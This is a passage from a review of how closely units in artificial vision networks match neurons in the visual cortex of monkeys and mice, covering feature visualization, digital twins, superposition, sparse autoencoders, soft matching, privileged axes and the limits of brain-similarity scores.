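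Similar-looking images for a unit and a neuron are weak evidence of a match, especially because the same kind of calculation produces both. Without extra constraints, this calculation tends to produce noisy patterns, so researchers add rules that favor more natural-looking ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-designed rules may introduce biases. If researchers use similar rules for units and neurons, the images may look alike partly because of those rules.

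Human judgment can add to the problem. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) computed images for a model of the human brain. For a region that responds to faces, the image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye from several runs. This gives clearer illustrations but also favors images that match the researcher's expectations.

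### When a network stands in for the brain

Researchers can test a computed image by showing it to the neuron, as Ding and colleagues did with mice. Their procedure, called an inception loop, computes the images with a digital twin. It combines the optimization that network researchers use with the recordings that physiologists rely on.

The twin's design may influence the answer, however, because the twin is itself a network. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex* distinguishes two ways to build one. Task-driven twins reuse features from a network trained on another task, such as classifying photographs, while data-driven twins learn everything from the recordings. Task-driven twins pose a particular risk here. If one describes V4 neurons as combinations of ImageNet features, the images it produces will probably contain those features, including small perpendicular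 lines along curves.

Data-driven twins are safer, but they still depend on design choices. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) trained twins of mouse V1 on the same recordings with the same objective and varied only the part of the network that processes images. A twin's accuracy in predicting responses did not fully determine how it represented images internally. The result supports using twins to predict responses, but it makes it risky to assume that a twin's inner workings match the brain's. The same doubt applies to the compact models of V4 neurons by Cowley and colleagues.

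Agreement between several models can also be misleading. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used AI models to describe what excites neurons in monkeys, generated pictures from the descriptions, and tested the pictures on a digital twin. The paper warns that features common in ImageNet are easy to describe, draw and model, so all the steps may agree without reflecting what the neuron prefers. Random ImageNet photographs strongly excited far fewer neurons in the same twin than the generated pictures did, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

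Researchers use three remedies. The strongest is to show the images to the animal, as Ding and colleagues did with their varied images but not with the striped birds. The second is to train twins on simulated cells. Ding and colleagues did this too, and those twins did not develop the two-part structure. The third is to check the images on another model. In the dual-feature study, the researchers computed images for V4 neurons with one network and tested them on a second, which had a different design and had learned from the recordings alone. The second network's predicted responses to these images still ranked near the top or bottom. But because both models learned from the same recordings, neither can reveal a preference that the recordings missed.

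### Comparing a unit, a neuron or a combination

Network researchers and physiologists also differ in what they count as one element. Physiologists usually describe one neuron at a time, while network researchers increasingly describe combinations of units, partly because many units each respond to several unrelated features.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained a very small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features often occurred together, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

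It works because the network can filter out most of the overlap. The corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. To read a feature's strength, the network measures how far the activity points in that feature's direction. If one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbors read 0.31 (cos 72°), and the other two read −0.81 (cos 144°). Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only the feature that is present, with a strength of 0.69.

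If two features that are not neighbors are present together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the subtraction removes. The feature between them reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, which survives the subtraction even though that feature is absent. The scheme is therefore useful only if features rarely coincide, and it also makes single dimensions hard to interpret. Along the horizontal axis, three of the five corners have positive values, so a unit that measured this axis would respond to three features.

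In convolutional networks, rectification acts on each unit separately, which Elhage and colleagues expect to encourage features to line up with units. They cite InceptionV1's curve detectors as a clear example. The features that researchers compare with neurons may therefore be among the easiest to find. Features spread over several units are left unmatched with neurons, which makes networks and brains look less alike than they might be.

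The sparse autoencoder is the usual remedy. In one common version, it calculates

f = TopK[E(x − b)]  and  x̂ = Df + b

Here *x* is a layer's activity at one image position and x̂ is the reconstruction. *E* and *D* are learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and TopK sets all but the *K* largest feature strengths to zero. For most of their networks, Colin and colleagues used 7,680 candidate features, ten times the number of units, and kept 38 at each position.

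Researchers choose those settings, and their choices affect which features they find, as the curve features of InceptionV1 showed. The features can also be hard to name. Colin and colleagues showed people what excites a feature, then asked them to click where it would appear in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labeled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of similar size. When other participants described the features in words, they were most confident about those of the model DINOv2 but agreed with one another least about them. Because confident labels can be wrong, there is reason for caution about any catalog that researchers labeled by hand. However, these features came from the end of each network, and curves or color contrasts in early layers may be easier to name.

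Searching over combinations of units also risks false matches, because among thousands of candidate features, some will resemble a given neuron's tuning by chance. Pospisil and colleagues addressed this problem for single units by choosing the best unit on one part of the data and testing it on another.

### Images that suppress a neuron

Many visual neurons fire steadily even when an animal looks at a plain gray screen, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it, whereas a neuron that is silent most of the time can only signal by firing more. A search for preferred images alone misses the decreases.

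In the dual-feature study, researchers examined both halves in macaques, recording 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4. They classified a neuron as "non-sparse" if its predicted responses to ImageNet photographs were not concentrated in a small fraction of the photographs. About 70 percent of the V1 neurons they kept and 80 percent of the V4 neurons were non-sparse, although there was no sharp line between sparse and non-sparse neurons. Neurons with a higher baseline tended to be less sparse.

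For each non-sparse neuron, the photographs that suppressed it most had as much in common with one another as those that excited it most. One V4 neuron might respond to a certain curved outline and be suppressed by a particular texture. The suppressing feature was usually not a simple opposite of the preferred one. Ordinary models of V1 cells do not predict this. In simulations, shifted versions of the preferred stripes suppressed simple cells most, and complex cells had no consistent suppressing image.

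The recordings partly support the predictions. The test photograph with the lowest predicted response usually reduced a non-sparse neuron's firing below its baseline. But the monkeys did not see the images that the researchers computed to suppress each neuron, so the full range of suppression remains a prediction.

The comparison depends on whether a unit is measured before or after rectification, which sets negative values to zero in most network units. After rectification, InceptionV1's best-studied curve detector is silent about 89 percent of the time, which makes it look more like a sparsely firing neuron. Before rectification, a unit's sum can be negative, and Fu used such values to map the regions that suppress a unit. Firing rates cannot be negative, so a negative sum corresponds at best to a neuron firing below its baseline.

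Comparing only preferred images can make a match look closer than it is, because the same images may strongly activate a unit and a neuron while different images suppress them. This problem affects curves the most of the three features, because the usual model of V4 curvature tuning has no term for suppression, whereas color opponency by definition includes it. A next step would be to compute the images that most suppress curve detectors and curvature-tuned neurons. People also tended to predict a unit's responses better when Borowski and colleagues showed them both its most and least activating images.

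### Differences in recording conditions

Because neurons' responses are noisy, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017) trained a network to predict V1 responses. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the recordings of 355 neurons. The ceiling was 0.851, so the network reached 66 percent of what was possible. Unless the correlation is divided by the ceiling, noise makes a real match look weaker, as it did in the comparison of AlexNet with V4.

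Averaging over repeated presentations reduces noise but also removes information about time. *Teacher Guided Architecture Search* (2018) used recordings from V4 and IT in which each image appeared 21 to 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. This short, early window probably favors networks like AlexNet, which process an image in a single pass, because some feedback from later brain areas would arrive after the window closes.

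| Difference | Likely effect on the match | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons are noisy and units are not | Looks weaker than it is | Repeated images and a noise ceiling |
| Neurons respond over time and receive feedback | Looks closer if researchers count only early spikes | Twins trained on responses to movies, by Ding and colleagues |
| Some animals are anesthetized | Unclear | Recordings from awake animals |
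| Networks receive pixel values, not cone signals | Color units look more like L−M cells than they are | Networks trained on images in another color space, by Harris and colleagues |
| Evidence for different features comes from different species | Partial matches in mice and macaques look like a match with one brain | The same procedure in both species, in the dual-feature study |

The effect of anesthesia is hard to separate from other differences between studies. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* found that a network trained directly on V1 recordings predicted responses better than the best layer of a network trained to classify photographs, an advantage an earlier study had not found. The paper lists the use of anesthetized rather than awake monkeys as one possible reason for the discrepancy, along with differences in the images and in how the networks were tuned.

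The last difference is that physiologists measure image size in degrees of the visual field, while a network receives pixels and has no viewing distance. In the dual-feature study, photographs were 6.7 degrees wide for recordings in macaque V1 and 30 degrees wide for those in V4. InceptionV1's curve detectors prefer a radius of around 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. That radius would be about 1.8 degrees in the V1 photographs and 8 degrees in the V4 photographs, so whether a neuron and a curve detector prefer the same curve depends on the display size.

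Scaling stimuli to the receptive field does not make units and neurons fully comparable, because the term is defined differently for each. A unit's receptive field usually includes every pixel that could affect its response, but Fu found that the pixels that matter in AlexNet's deeper layers tend to cluster near the center. A shape that fills half of a unit's receptive field may therefore be larger, relative to the part that matters, than a shape that fills half of a neuron's measured field. This could make units seem to prefer smaller or more sharply curved shapes than neurons do.

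## Does the match hold for whole populations of units, beyond chosen examples?

Schubert and colleagues found 15 high-low frequency detectors among the 256 units in one layer of InceptionV1. Even if mouse V1 contained an exact counterpart for each, we would learn nothing about the other 241 units. Curve detectors and color units raise the same problem, because researchers started with a recognizable feature and then looked for it in the other system. These examples show that units and neurons can match, but to find out how often they do, researchers have to score every unit and neuron, including the ones nobody can describe.

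Researchers also have to compare units and neurons in both directions, because a network with thousands of units might contain a good match for every recorded neuron even if most of its units correspond to nothing in the brain.

### Regression and matching

Most population comparisons use regression. Researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, then predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the units in a layer:

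ŷⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ

Here *xᵢ* is the response of unit *i* and ŷⱼ is the predicted response of neuron *j*. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on some of the images, then score the predictions by their correlation with recorded responses to the remaining images.

Matching does not allow this mixing, because it compares units and neurons one pair at a time. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, defined a version that works when the two systems differ in size:

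s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

*Pᵢⱼ* is the share of unit *i* assigned to neuron *j*, and the program finds the shares that give the highest total correlation, weighted by those shares. Shares cannot be negative, all units have equal total shares, and so do all neurons. With equal numbers of units and neurons, the best assignment pairs them one to one, and *s* is the average correlation of the pairs. With unequal numbers, some units are divided among several neurons, which is why the method is called "soft" matching.

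A toy example shows how far the two scores can differ. Suppose one neuron responds to curves and another to red. In the network, one unit gives the sum of these two signals and the other gives their difference.

| Image | Curve neuron | Red neuron | Sum unit | Difference unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red curve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gray curve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
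| Gray straight line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from scale, the network's code is the neurons' code rotated by 45 degrees. Regression recovers both neurons perfectly, because half the sum of the two units gives the curve neuron and half their difference gives the red neuron. But neither unit correlates above 0.71 with either neuron, so the matching score is 0.71. The gap between the regression and matching scores grows with the number of features each unit mixes. If each unit mixed 100 unrelated features equally, regression could still be perfect, but no unit would correlate above 0.1 with any neuron.

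This problem also arises with real data. Prince et al. (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, studied selectivity for faces and scenes and found that typical regression analyses did not distinguish networks whose units were tuned like the brain's from networks whose units were not. They recommend allowing only a few weights, all positive. Under this rule, the regression in the toy example could not recover the red neuron, because that requires a negative weight on the difference unit.

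Matching each neuron to its best partner, without the rule about equal shares, has a different weakness: it makes wide layers look similar to almost anything. Khosla and Williams give the example of two small networks with three units each and no tuning in common, and a larger network that contains all six kinds of unit. Best-partner matching gives both small networks a perfect score against the large one, while soft matching gives each 0.5.

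### Do individual units matter?

Comparing single units with single neurons would have little point if a layer's code were equally good in any rotation. Elhage and colleagues call a layer's axes, one per unit, "privileged" if something in the network encourages features to line up with them, but even then features do not always line up.

Khosla and Williams applied a random rotation to the code in the first layer of AlexNet, where the filters include clear edge detectors. Hardly any trace of edge detection remained in the individual filters afterward, though a rotation-invariant measure would score the two sets as identical.

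For deeper layers, researchers rotated one network's activity a little at a time and measured its soft-matching score against a second network after each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers, whereas it would not have changed if the axes were arbitrary. This held for networks that differed in their random starting weights, design or training images. Individual units therefore match across networks more than chance would predict, though the test covered only convolutional networks trained on small photographs.

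Rectification probably explains much of this. Without it, the next layer could undo any rotation, so the choice of axes would make no difference. In the toy example, rectification turns the difference unit's −1 into 0. The red straight line then produces 1 and 0, half of what the red curve produces, so no weighted sum of the two units can recover either neuron exactly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers the more general explanation that the task's constraints produce privileged axes.

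Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to brain recordings. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that the axes have advantages such as fewer active neurons and less wiring. The shared axes are the most direct evidence that the match between networks and brains holds for individual units across a population.

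A consistent effect can still be small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rotation test to 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. When they matched units between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. In two sets of human brain scans, rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 and from 0.071 to 0.052. A rotation chosen to maximize the match did better than the original axes in nearly every comparison, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". The figures for vision may differ, but privileged axes do not imply that most units have close partners.

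Matching also distinguishes between models that regression cannot tell apart. Khosla and Williams compared four networks with fMRI scans of four people who had each seen 1,000 photographs three times. fMRI measures changes in blood supply in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Regression scores ranked the networks similarly in three visual pathways of the brain, even though only one of them, the ventral stream, mainly serves object recognition. Soft matching favored the ventral stream, as neuroscientists would expect for networks trained to recognize objects, and favored convolutional networks over transformers there. But a voxel contains a vast number of neurons, so the test provides little evidence about single cells.

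### Combinations that make more sense than single neurons

Even if the axes carry information, they may not be the best way to describe a population. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for combinations of units that respond to more coherent sets of images than single units do.

They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that excite it most. A separate network judged the similarity in place of human raters. It agreed with people only moderately, with a best score of 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To find directions, they used K-means clustering, which groups images that evoke similar patterns of activity across all the units. In one early layer of a ResNet-50, the resulting directions scored higher than both the layer's 256 units and the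 features of a sparse autoencoder.

The same procedure gave similar results on two datasets recorded from macaque IT. One contained the responses of 449 recording sites to 1,379 images of faces and objects, and the other contained the responses of 159 neurons to 2,100 faces. In both, combinations of neurons were more interpretable than single neurons. In fMRI scans of eight people, combinations of voxels were also more consistent than single voxels between people and between scanning sessions.

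These results fit the idea that brains, like networks, spread some features over many neurons. But a combination averages out recording noise, which by itself would make it more consistent than a single voxel. Klindt and colleagues also found that combinations beat single units in untrained networks, so the advantage does not show that a brain or a network has learned those features.

Researchers began using sparse autoencoders in brain comparisons in 2025 and 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) describes a method that trains an autoencoder on a network's activity, then compares each resulting feature with each fMRI voxel as people view the same photographs. Zhang, Tian and colleagues used autoencoders on models that process video, sound and text together in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026). They traced the models' ability to predict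 brain activity to a small subset of features, and removing those features weakened the predictions in all three cases tested. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) deals with transformers trained on neural data.

In this work, the autoencoder describes a network, which then serves as a model of the brain or predicts its activity. Training an autoencoder on recorded neurons is harder because autoencoders need so much data. Gorton used about 5 billion samples to look for missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, whereas the mice in the bipartite-cell study saw about 5,000 photographs.

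### A small core that networks and people share

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) used principal component analysis to re-express each layer as a set of uncorrelated dimensions, which avoided the choice between single units and hand-picked directions. They then used regression to predict each dimension from other systems. A dimension's universality is the typical correlation between its actual and predicted values when the predictions come from the other networks. Its brain similarity is the average correlation when they come from the fMRI responses of each of eight people to 872 photographs.

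| Networks | What differs | Dimensions tested |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Random starting weights | 36,596 |
| 19 | Design | 149,743 |
| 9 | Training task | 43,132 |
| 20, untrained | Random weights | 9,413 |

In every set of trained networks that Chen and Bonner tested, most dimensions scored near zero on both universality across networks and similarity to the brain. A small subset scored high on both, and almost no dimensions were similar to the brain without also being common to the networks. This pattern appeared in every layer they sampled and for every person. When they reduced each network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its overall similarity to the brain did not fall and in some cases rose slightly.

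The untrained networks also had some dimensions in common, because even random filters pick up regularities in photographs. Those dimensions were much less similar to the brain, so learning adds to the similarity beyond what chance and image statistics produce. Similarly, Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions that recur across their 162 networks predicted activity in macaque IT well.

Chen and Bonner's results support universality for a core of features, but not for most of what a network represents. Their dimensions are rotated combinations of units, so the study cannot show whether single units match. The relationship did hold when they predicted each dimension from one best-matching response instead of a weighted sum.

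The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that the overall similarity measure depends mostly on the dimensions with the most variance. A network can therefore have many low-variance dimensions with no counterpart in the brain, and these will barely affect the measure. *Representation Biases* adds that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as the features' complexity, so a high-variance dimension need not be important.

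People seem to share far more than ten dimensions with one another. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned people's responses with a method that allows rotation and found shared dimensions spread across nearly four orders of magnitude, from the strongest to the very weak. If this is right, the few dimensions that account for most of the similarity between networks and people are only a fraction of what human brains share.

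### Why a high score may mean little

Regression scores rarely differ much between networks. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that all the architectures tested explained human visual cortex equally well after training and fitting. This could mean that design matters little to the visual system, or that the score is too coarse to detect the difference.

Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung tested the second possibility in *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023). They replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew, then checked whether the usual scores would identify it among several candidates. The results varied widely and depended on things unrelated to the design, such as the choice of images. The scores were also poor at identifying broad features of the architecture. A high score against real neurons is therefore weak evidence that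 a network meets the strictest standard for a match, which is being built like the brain.

Untrained networks can also score well. In 2019, Santiago Cadena and colleagues found that a network with random weights predicted the responses of neurons in mouse visual cortex as well as the same network trained on ImageNet. Pospisil and colleagues found units with moderately good curvature fits in an untrained AlexNet. The mouse result is especially relevant to high-low frequency detectors, because the bipartite cells were found in mice. A good regression score for mouse V1 would not show that training had produced any particular feature.

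Until about ten years ago, networks that recognized objects better also tended to predict neurons better. Mineault reviews evidence that this trend has ended. Networks still account for only about half of the variance in IT responses, and scores have stayed similar for a decade. Drew Linsley and colleagues found in 2025 that, among networks with an accuracy above roughly 70 percent, the more accurate ones predicted neurons in high-level visual areas less well. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found the same year that more training data kept bringing networks' behavior closer to people's, while the networks' match with neurons leveled off.

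Mineault also describes work by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, who reversed the usual regression and predicted a network's units from neurons. This was harder than predicting neurons from units, which suggests that networks represent features that the recorded neurons lack. The usual regression cannot detect these extra features because it can give them a weight of zero. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images did better on the reversed test.

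Metamers, images that differ physically but produce the same response, show a different kind of mismatch. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) computed images that produced nearly the same activity in a chosen network layer as a natural image did. People often could not recognize the images matched to a late layer. Changes to the networks made the images more recognizable but did not eliminate the mismatch. Other networks tended to fail on the same images as people, so some of the invariances belong to one network and not to vision in general. A network's score on standard brain benchmarks did not predict how recognizable its metamers were.

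The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys equally well but differed in how well they could control that activity. Researchers used each model to make a series of images intended to drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far beyond its usual range. This test is much closer to the inception loops for single neurons than to a regression score, because the animal sees images that the model was never fitted to.

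Brains differ from one another, so no model could match them all perfectly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should pass if it is as close to a brain as another individual's brain is.

### Curves, colors and frequency borders

The scores described here summarize whole layers or brain areas, so we cannot tell from them whether curve detectors, color units or high-low frequency detectors match better than the units around them. Chen and Bonner found shared dimensions in early as well as late layers, which is encouraging for all three. The failures also affect these units less than units for whole objects, because these units form in the early and middle layers. The unrecognizable metamers came from late layers, and the decline in prediction concerns high-level brain areas.

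For curves, Pospisil and colleagues came closest to a population test by searching for the AlexNet unit that best matched each V4 neuron. Many neurons could share one unit, so the result does not show how many units have a counterpart in V4. Repeating the search on randomly rotated copies of AlexNet's layers would make the test more informative. If units in the rotated copies matched the neurons equally well, the match would be a property of the layer as a whole rather than of its individual units.

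Matching single units to single neurons can also be too strict for curves. Suppose ten units cover the circle evenly, 36 degrees apart, and a neuron prefers an orientation halfway between two of them. If the units and the neuron all have bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the neuron's correlation is only about 0.77 with either neighbor but about 0.95 with their sum. The low score would reflect where the two systems happen to divide the circle. If Fel and colleagues are right that curve orientation forms a single loop in the network's activity, researchers should compare that loop with a V4 population instead of comparing individual units with individual neurons.

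V4 may not be organized around separate features for curves and colors. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* leaves open whether V4 neurons' combinations of color, texture, curvature and object structure reduce to a small set of components that many neurons share. Neurons in the macaque's face areas seem to share components in this way, with about 50 axes for facial identity.

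fMRI is better suited to color than to curvature or frequency borders. The voxels in Chen and Bonner's data were 1.8 millimeters wide. In macaques, the color-sensitive globs are millimeters across, but V4's curvature patches measure about half a millimeter, so a voxel of that size would blend several of them. Human cortex may have larger patches, but a voxel would still average over neurons that prefer different orientations of a curve. For color, Bun and Horwitz came close to a population comparison when they found similar proportions of units and V1 complex cells that combine color with luminance, but this does not establish that individual units and neurons respond alike.

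Researchers could test high-low frequency detectors at the population level largely with existing material, by running the photographs from the mouse study through InceptionV1. They could then use soft matching, with a rotated control, to compare the 256 units of the network's fourth layer with the V1 neurons. This would show whether the fifteen detectors have closer matches among the neurons than the other 241 units do. Ordinary regression could not settle this, because a weighted sum of simple edge and texture units might predict a bipartite cell as well as a detector does.
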